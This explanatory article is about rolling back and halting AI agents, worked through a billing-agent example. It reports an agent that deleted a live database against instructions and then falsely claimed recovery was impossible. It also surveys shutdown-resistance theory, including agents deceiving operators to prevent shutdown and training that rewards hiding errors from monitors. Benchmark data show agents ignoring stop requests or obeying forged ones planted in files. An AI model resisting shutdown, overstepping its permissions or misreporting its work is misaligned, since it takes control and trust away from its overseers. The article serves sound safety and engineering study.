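Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with agents built on GPT-5.4, then removed one part at a time.

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent carried on from the failure) | 62.2% |
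| Context and files, with the note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context only, with the note | 43.9% |

Restoring the context alone did much worse than restoring nothing, probably because the model then had a record of the files as they used to be, while the files had changed. The billing agent would have the same problem if somebody cut its context back to the moment before it charged customer 413. The customer would still have been charged, but the agent would have no record of it.

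The main test probably overstates how well the system works. After each failed submission, the agent received feedback from a checking program on which requirement it had missed, and a billing agent would rarely get such precise feedback. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

### Sagas for the outside world

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published *Sagas*, a paper about database jobs that run for a long time. A database can normally treat a job as a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. But to do so it may have to lock records until the job ends, and a job that runs for hours would keep everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the job into short transactions that take effect immediately, and pairing each one with a compensating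 transaction. In outline, with a last step that any practical version needs, the method is:

1. Divide the task into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which either finishes or changes nothing. Write a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ, for each step.
2. Run the steps in order and log each one.
3. If all *n* steps succeed, the task is complete.
4. If the task fails or somebody halts it after step Tⱼ, run the compensating actions in reverse, from Cⱼ back to C₁.
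5. If a compensating action fails, try it again. If it keeps failing, give the case to a person.

A task that stops after three steps therefore runs T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent created a customer record and attached an invoice to it, the company has to remove the invoice before it can remove the record.

To undo the whole move of customer 412, the company would restore the old record with a "do not bill" mark, refund the charge and delete the new record. It should email a correction last, even though strict reverse order would put the email first because emailing was the agent's last action. If the correction went first, the customer might read about a refund that later failed.

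### Which billing steps the company can undo

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Some only read and need no undo. Reversible actions have an exact opposite, compensable ones can be offset well enough to be acceptable, and irreversible ones can't be offset at a reasonable cost. (They call the read-only class "idempotent", which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

| Billing step | Class | How to undo it | What may remain |
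|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old record | Read-only | No undo needed | Nothing |
| Create the new record | Reversible | Delete it | Nothing, if no other system has used it |
| Charge the balance | Compensable | Refund it | Overdraft fees and an annoyed customer |
| Delete the old record | Irreversible without a backup | Restore it from a backup | Any changes made since the backup |
| Email the customer | Compensable | Send a correction | Whatever the customer did after the first email |

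These labels involve some judgement. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, but a billing company that considers a refund sufficient can reasonably call the payment compensable.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back to go when a user changes the instructions. The agent program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns to the point just before it, and keeps all earlier work. They tested this in 1,008 runs, in which agents built on DeepSeek-V3 used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

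| Response to the change | Average score | Finished steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Add it to the instructions but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Returning to the earliest conflict did about as well as starting again and wasted far less work. But the published algorithm has two weaknesses that would matter to the billing company. Its search skips reversible actions, so if the agent copied a wrong balance into the new record and then charged that amount, the program would return to just before the charge and leave the wrong balance in the record. It also undoes actions from oldest to newest, so it would try to remove a customer record before the invoice attached to it.

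### Why 413 refunds rarely all succeed

Even a simple refund sometimes fails, perhaps because the customer has closed the account. Suppose each refund succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 413 succeed is 0.99⁴¹³, or about 1.6%, and the company should expect about four failures. For a 95% chance that every refund succeeds, refunds would have to fail only about once in 8,000 attempts.

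Undoing everything is harder still. It would take 1,650 actions: 413 refunds, 413 deletions of new records, 412 restorations of old records and 412 correction emails. If each action succeeded 99.9% of the time, the rollback would finish without a failure only 19% of the time.

Retrying helps with temporary faults. If each failed refund had an independent 99% chance of succeeding on a second attempt, the chance that all 413 went through would rise to about 96%. But a refund that failed because the account was closed will probably fail again.

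The company should therefore handle each customer's rollback separately and list any failures for staff. A program that stopped at the first failed refund would complete only about 97 refunds on average, while one that continued would leave staff with about four customers to phone.

### Who writes the compensating action

Programmers can write compensating actions in advance for a fixed task, but an agent may choose steps that nobody planned. Researchers have tried several ways to deal with this problem.

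*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary software to decide whether to undo an agent's changes and to carry out the undo. Its agents repair faults in cloud services, using up to 20 commands per attempt. The software records the state of the service before each attempt and afterwards calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise a separate program undoes the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

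STRATUS's agents, built on GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems when they could undo a failed attempt and try again. They solved three when they could retry but not undo, and two when they had a single attempt. This is good evidence that a failed repair makes the next one harder, although 13 problems is a small sample. A second set of 18 problems is less informative. STRATUS solved nine, but in eight of the problems it could clear the simulated fault by restarting the affected part, which may not work with real faults.

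Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves the service in a worse state than the original fault did, if every undo works exactly. They acknowledge that exact undo is hard when an action affects outside systems. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one example, a bad update raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would get worse service in the meantime.

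In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model writes the compensating actions and a separate validation agent checks them. This would suit tasks that nobody planned for, but the model and the validation agent could make the same mistake. For example, the model might pair the billing charge with a "void payment" tool that works only until the payment settles, and the validation agent might approve it.

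SagaLLM's published tests don't show how often that happens, because they consist of four scheduling puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding, with no success rates and no real bookings to cancel. They do show why an agent needs a log, since a model that loses track of completed actions can't be relied on to reverse them. In one puzzle, a driver had reached the airport at 12:40, but when a traffic alert arrived at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which the driver left for the airport after 1:00.

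*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. RAC first looks for a compensating action supplied by the agent's developer, then for one listed by the tool's maker, and asks a language model for one only if it finds neither. It logs each tool call before running it. When a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it undoes everything in reverse order.

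Perera and colleagues tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Two were scheduling jobs in which machines broke down temporarily or permanently. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the last booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried each task three times.

| Approach | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Failed third booking |
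|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions to recover | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| RAC | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM's published code didn't run properly, so Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a version they had repaired. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown task without limits, that version made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Compensating actions have real effects, so a program that issued thousands of mistaken refunds would itself need to be halted.

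A stronger model, GPT-5.4, didn't help with the flights. RAC and the other approaches each failed all three attempts. Three attempts are weak evidence, since two successes in three are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Even so, cancelling two flights is a much easier rollback than refunding 413 customers.

RAC's most worrying feature is that it treats a tool as having changed nothing if it finds no compensating action. Perera and colleagues explain that a stricter rule would block harmless tools, such as one that prints a line of text, because printing has no "unprint" action. In the billing task, however, RAC might find no way to unsend an email and so skip all 412 emails during rollback.

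The company can catch many such mistakes before the task begins by running each action and its compensating action on a test account, then comparing the account before and after. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found many rollback mechanisms but almost no measurements of how well agents recover, and no agreed definition of a recovered agent. *UndoBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure recovery separately from ordinary competence, using 36 business workflows and 36 faults.

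### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Recovery was technically easy, but the agent's wrong answer made it hard to know that recovery was possible, and could easily have persuaded a less stubborn user to start over.

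Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the databases agents use for development from live ones. This separation is a better safeguard than a good backup because it prevents agents from deleting the live database in the first place. The billing company can't fully adopt it, since its agent has to change live records, but it can make sure that staff know how to restore a record without asking the agent.

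### What a restore can break

Restoring a checkpoint can cause harm. If the company returns the agent to a point just before it charged customer 413, the agent program may send the charge again. If the repeated request has a new key, the payment company would accept it. *Always-On Agents* describes research on attacks that exploit such restores. The proposed defence is to record every irreversible effect and check that record before deciding whether to replay the old run or start a new branch.

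A restore can also bring back permissions that have been withdrawn. Suppose a manager approves the charges at 9:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:00. If the approval is recorded only in the agent's context, restoring the 9:30 checkpoint brings it back. The payment company should therefore hold the current permission and check it at each charge. Then, if the agent's key has been revoked, restoring the file that contains it will not make the key work again.

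Undoing an agent's action can also erase changes other people have made since. Suppose a customer owed $86 in the old system, the agent set the balance to zero after charging them, and the customer then made a $20 purchase. If the company refunds the $86 and restores the old balance from a backup, the balance will omit the $20 purchase. Adding $86 to the current balance gives the correct figure, $106. Garcia-Molina and Salem made the same point about airline seats. To cancel a booking, a program should subtract one from the current number of seats sold, because restoring the earlier number would erase bookings made since.

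STRATUS avoids some of these conflicts by letting only one of its agents make changes at a time. That lock wouldn't stop a clerk from editing a billing record, so the billing company's rollback program would have to check whether anyone had changed a record since the agent did.

An agent with administrator rights may be able to delete backups. The company should keep its backups in a separate account, under credentials the agent doesn't have, and set them so that nobody can delete them for a fixed period. It should protect the log in the same way. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) tested an agent program that kept its recovery records in the same process as the agent. When the researchers introduced a fault, the program lost every affected session.

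### Spending approvals where undo fails

Since reviewers get worse as requests pile up, the company should save their attention for actions it can't undo. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. The expected benefit of reviewing an action is:

chance that the action is harmful × share of harmful actions the reviewer catches × loss if the harm remains × chance that the undo fails

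Suppose again that one action in 500 is harmful, the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions, and each harmful action that isn't undone costs $2,000. A review then saves, on average, $2.40 multiplied by the chance that the undo fails. If each review costs $1 of staff time, it is worth reviewing the deletion of a record that has no backup, because the undo is certain to fail. If undoing the creation of a new record fails 1% of the time, reviewing it would save only 2.4 cents.

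The rule depends on correct labels, which are easy to get wrong. In one test by Zhuang and colleagues, an agent had to catalogue a set of astronomical images without changing six deliberately damaged test files among them. It ran the cataloguing command with a wrong setting and overwrote all six, although generating a catalogue sounds like it only involves reading files and creating a new one. The agent had no checkpoints, and the damaged files it later made as replacements didn't match the originals. An agent with checkpoints made the same mistake, but it went back to just before the command and finished the task.

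Even a low error rate lets many dangerous actions through, because most actions are harmless. Suppose the Anthropic model that rated 0.8% of tool calls irreversible was wrong about one in 1,000 of the others. About 990 irreversible actions in every million tool calls would run without approval, compared with the 8,000 it flagged.

The company also has to consider how much it could lose. Suppose 5% of the actions it labels reversible are actually irreversible. If a harmful action would cost $2,000, reviewing an action labeled reversible is worth only 12 cents. If it would cost $100,000, as losing the whole customer database might, the review is worth $6. The company should therefore require approval for deleting the database even if it trusts its backup.

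The company should treat a new tool as irreversible until somebody has tested undoing its actions, unless the tool can only read data. Labels that mark an action as reversible also need an expiry date. For example, the company can delete a new customer record without consequences today, but not after the new system has billed the customer.

Changing the task is often better than adding approvals. Zhai and colleagues recommend giving agents tools with a built-in undo and moving irreversible steps to the end. The billing agent could mark each old record inactive instead of deleting it. After thirty days, when most overcharged customers would probably have complained, a separate program could delete all 1,000 records after a single approval. The mail service could also hold each email for an hour before sending it. The agent takes six seconds per customer, so all 412 emails would still be on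 hold when the operator halted it at customer 413, and staff could cancel them.

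## The theory of interruptible agents and its bearing on practice

Since the mid-2010s, a small body of mathematical theory has developed about whether an agent's training or goals give it a reason to avoid a halt, or to bring one about. Most of this theory assumes that the stop button works, whereas engineers ask whether a halt will work and mostly assume that the machine is indifferent to it.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

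*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip.

If the robot treats those shutdowns as part of the task, it values a trip outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 for staying indoors, so it learns to stay indoors. In the same way, a robot could learn to disable its stop button, or to seek interruptions if they increased its reward.

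Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their first step is to change how an interruption enters the robot's experience. If being carried indoors is just something that happens outside, like a flat battery, an ordinary learner will take it into account. In their scheme, an interruption instead replaces the robot's own choice of action for a while. The scheme has three parts:

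- A rule, *I*, gives the probability of calling for an interruption in the current situation, for example because an operator has sent a signal.
- A substitute policy, π_INT, chooses the robot's actions during the interruption, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff.
- A number, θ, gives the probability that an interruption takes effect once the rule has called for it.

If the robot's own policy would choose action *a* with probability π(*a*), the robot actually takes it with probability

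θ*I* × π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*)

The second step is to use a learning method that ignores the substituted actions. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every action, both update the estimate in the same way:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. The methods differ in the last term. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if the robot doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes.

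Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns nothing in itself, and γ is close to 1.

| Weather | What the robot does next | Value Q-learning uses | Value Sarsa uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Carries a box | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | Stops, because a person interrupts | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot trained with Q-learning therefore goes outside, while one trained with Sarsa stays indoors. Sarsa needs only a small correction. When someone interrupts the robot, the update should use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it.

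The formal definition compares the robot's policy with the best policy for a world without interruptions, in the situations that the interrupted robot actually encounters. The robot's policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule *I* and every substitute policy, there is some schedule for θ, rising towards 1, under which the difference in value between the robot's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero over time. A weaker version requires only the average difference to shrink to zero.

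Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets the stronger version if the world has finitely many states and the robot can get from any state to any other. They prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, but that can learn every deterministic world a computer could simulate. High intelligence therefore doesn't by itself make a learner resist interruption. The proofs assume that the designers chose the right rewards, so they wouldn't help with a billing agent rewarded for overcharging.

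### A button that sometimes does nothing

Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the button works after somebody has pressed it, not the chance that somebody presses it. An engineer would object that θ has to stay below 1 while the robot learns, which means the button must sometimes fail. The robot needs those failures because it has to keep trying every action. If people interrupted it every time it went outside, it would never discover what carrying a box earns.

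In the terminology of industrial shutdown systems, 1 − θ is a probability of failure on demand that the designers have added deliberately. One schedule in the paper sets this probability at *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in the current situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the button becomes more reliable slowly as *n* grows.

| Earlier visits to the situation | Chance that a press does nothing |
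|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 40,000 | 0.5%, the target for the hypothetical reactor |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A second schedule sets the chance at *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps since the start. With *c* = 1, the chance would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable from the start but gives the robot fewer chances to explore. Designers can avoid this trade-off by training the robot somewhere harmless, freezing its policy and then setting θ to 1, but not if the robot must keep learning while in use.

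A learner that behaves as if no halt will come also has no reason to prepare for one. A billing agent trained this way would have no reason to finish each customer before starting the next, since that habit helps only if somebody stops it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a halt at 2 am every night, where the agent should also arrange its work so that the halt does little damage. They suspect this may need a completely different solution.

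### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that plans ahead instead of learning from past interruptions. The agent aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would do so. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

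- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, because such a judge blocks the action only when it would do harm. They also prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm.

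Real people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability *p*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × *p* + 0.4 × (−20) × (1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 8

This beats switching off only if *p* is above 8/14, or about 0.57. The more confident the agent is that its action is good, the better the person has to be.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring pays if the person is right more than |
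|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 57% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 90% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 98% of the time |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a clear task and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. The danger is that an overconfident agent would treat a competent operator the same way.

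The formula assumes that the person makes both kinds of mistake equally often, but people who review agents' actions mostly err by approving too much. Suppose a reviewer approves every good action and blocks 13.6% of bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. In the first example, deferring to this reviewer is worth 6 − 0.864 × 8, or about −0.9, so the agent should switch itself off. An agent that is 95% confident still has no reason to bypass the reviewer, who never blocks a good action and occasionally prevents harm. In this model, agents have an incentive to bypass a person because that person wrongly refuses some good actions, which gives companies another reason to keep false halts rare.

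Making an agent less certain strengthens its incentive to defer but also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game also treats the person's decision as the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with another source might disable the switch, use that source, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

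Later work has tested the game's other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the original patterns are usually unrealistic. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if the person is only partly rational, an agent will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's preferences rather than relying on a single best guess.

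A deeper objection is that designers may make the agent uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and run experiments to find out. It would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them, because their objection wouldn't settle which drug works better.

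### Corrigibility and the value of being switched off

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2026) explains the appeal of this as a target: designers don't have to specify everything that people value. For an agent with a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues set five requirements:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
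2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. It otherwise does its job.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for its task while the button is unpressed and for shutting down once somebody presses it, but the second reward is hard to choose. Suppose the task is worth 100 to the agent and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort of doing either reduces the value of the task to 95.

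| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

With a reward of 20, the agent does best by preventing the button press, for instance by deceiving its operators, while with a reward of 200 it does best by causing the press. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards set too low or too high create these incentives. They also warn that an agent with an incentive to have the button pressed, but no way to reach it, might do harm to get someone to press it.

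Only the middle row works, because the agent gains nothing from changing the odds. But this agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, and its designers have to keep the two values matched for every task it might take on. Soares and colleagues examined several variations and could not show that any met all five requirements.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the problem doesn't depend on a particular reward scheme. The agent in Thornley's model can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or press the button itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six assumptions behind the first theorem:

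- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if one outcome in a gamble is swapped for another it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about what results from tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

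Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is pressed will try to cause a press. A billing agent that valued every completed move would prefer moving 1,000 customers to moving 413, so it would try to prevent the halt.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. But Thornley argues, in Benavoli and colleagues' summary, that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Perez adds that a patient agent can have a stronger incentive to avoid being halted, because it gives more weight to what it could achieve later.

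Thorstad's main objection is that the model leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a person's request gives an agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes may dislike defying one. The sixth assumption would then fail.

This is a good reply to the claim Thorstad targets, that a useful agent would probably cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. It is less reassuring about an ordinary halt. A bare "stop" at customer 413 gives the agent little information about what has gone wrong. The reply also works only if the agent already cares about the operator's wishes, and a faulty agent may not.

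Thornley himself proposes an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length. It would try to do well in a short run or a long one but would never sacrifice anything to change the run's length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple simulated agents to behave this way while collecting coins on a grid. Thorstad objects that the agents give up too much. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an ordinary agent chooses the long run. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 5.5 coins on average, yet it gets a perfect score on a measure that compares it only with the best possible run of the same length.

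### Obedience first, or shutdown as the goal

Another approach is to penalise disobedience, but any fixed penalty can be too small. A penalty of 1,000 for ignoring a stop command deters an agent whose remaining work is worth 500 but not one whose work is worth 5,000. Benavoli and colleagues show that making it never permissible to evade a shutdown command requires a penalty infinitely larger than any reward for the task, which no ordinary scale of utility allows.

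One proposal is to give the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Obedience means shutting down if the person says "shut down" and staying on otherwise.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this simple rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Perez points out that it is also safe only if the surrounding systems can cope with a sudden stop. When outcomes are uncertain, strict priority would also make the agent do nothing rather than move 1,000 customers, even if doing nothing lowered its chance of ever disobeying by only one in a million. Designers would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, which would bring back some of the trade-off they wanted to eliminate.

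Vincent Conitzer has proposed an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. Perez explains that a weak agent couldn't achieve this, so it would settle for its second goal, the useful work its makers assigned. An agent capable enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down, much as a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Perez objects that the scheme protects people only if developers then stop building stronger AI, and nothing in the design can make them. The warning from Soares and colleagues also applies, since a billing agent that wanted to be switched off but couldn't manage it alone might start overcharging customers to make staff halt it.

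### How often agents ignore a stop request

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in contrived laboratory tests, but they do so less often in ordinary situations. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%, compared with 26% for avoiding effort.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found even lower rates of non-compliance when they inserted stop requests into records of ordinary coding work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each task. The agents could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from their operator. Overall, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases in one set of tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

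The signature check made a large difference. The next table covers Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the 3.6% rate. For the last column, Biyani and colleagues hid a forged stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, so the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Ignored or refused a stop, with signature check | Ignored or refused a stop, no signature check | Obeyed a forged stop |
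|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests were unsigned, the models that ignored the most genuine requests generally also obeyed the fewest forged ones. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion of an unsigned message. Suspicion doesn't explain all of it, because in the developers' sessions 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had verified the signature. Some of those agents cited unfinished work. One agent, ordered to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, took the order as a reason to finish quickly.

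These rates cover only the agents' replies. The researchers blocked any further commands, so an agent's agreement to stop did not show that its processes would end. An agent that talked its operator out of sending a stop request would have counted as fully compliant. The study therefore tests the first of the five requirements for corrigibility but not the second or third.

Resistance is also rare in the record of real harm, where Perez found two cases among the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system planning to avoid a halt, since both could have simpler causes. But the data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, which Perez considers a sign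 that agents now work around controls outside the laboratory too.

### Language models learn differently

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that keep a value for every action and update it as they work. A language model usually stays fixed during a task, so halting the billing agent at customer 413 doesn't teach it to avoid halts. The model learns when developers train it on practice tasks or on people's choices between pairs of answers.

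Halts can still affect that training. Suppose the developers train the next version on the company's logs and score each run by the number of customers moved. A run that staff halted scores 413, and an uninterrupted run scores 1,000. Training then favours whatever habits led to fewer halts, which might include careful billing but also hiding errors from the monitor.

Discarding the halted runs doesn't solve this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to introduce a bias. If staff halt half of the careless runs and the developers delete them, the remaining careless runs are the ones nobody caught, so carelessness looks better than it is.

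The fix for Sarsa is hard to copy, because developers would have to estimate how each halted run would have ended. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, a kind of policy search that adjusts the model directly towards behaviour that scored well. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Their definition is still a useful standard for language models, but their guarantees don't apply.

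Training on people's choices has a different weakness. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers even when they can't rank them, and may choose differently if asked again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks less than fully rational to the model. That weakens the agent's reason to defer to the person in the off-switch game.

Training may also not determine how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved that if an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training, it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces it in a new situation. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. Results from Biyani and colleagues suggest that models generalise unevenly. Qwen failed to comply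 with 0.9% of stop requests in one set of coding tasks and 11.7% in another.

Such swings are also a problem for the planning theories, which assume that an agent has stable preferences about being switched off. A language model's response can depend on the wording of the request and the task it interrupts.

### Obeying a halt and being halted

*Human Control* (2023) models the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, and counts the shutdown as complete only when any sub-agents have stopped too. Much of the theory concerns the decision to obey, while the engineering of shutdown layers concerns the shutdown itself.

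Suppose a company halts its agent by sending the model a stop request, and the agent program shuts everything down once the model agrees. If the model complies 96.4% of the time, as the agents did overall on Terminal-Bench 2, and the program then works 99% of the time, the halt fails in 1 − 0.964 × 0.99, or about 4.6%, of cases. Cutting the program's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers this only to 3.7%. If the original program instead acts directly on the operator's command, without waiting for the model to agree, the halt fails in 1% of cases.

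The agent's goals still matter after that change, because the 1% figure holds only if the agent's errors are independent of faults in the halt. They may not be independent if the agent has a reason to avoid halts. The theory gives conditions under which an agent would have no such reason, but nobody has shown that a current language model meets them.

The billing company can still use some of the theory. It can keep halts out of any score used to train or reward the agent, and it can investigate agents that seem to provoke halts as well as those that avoid them. If it sends the model a stop request before revoking the keys, it can sign the request and give a reason. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with a signature check, agents complied most often when told that the team that requested the task had cancelled it.

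Soares and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified what a safe shutdown is, and they admit that this is unrealistic for agents in general. Engineers can supply that specification for the billing agent. Its shutdown is safe when the agent has no working keys, no charge is awaiting an answer, and the old record of every partly moved customer is marked "do not bill".
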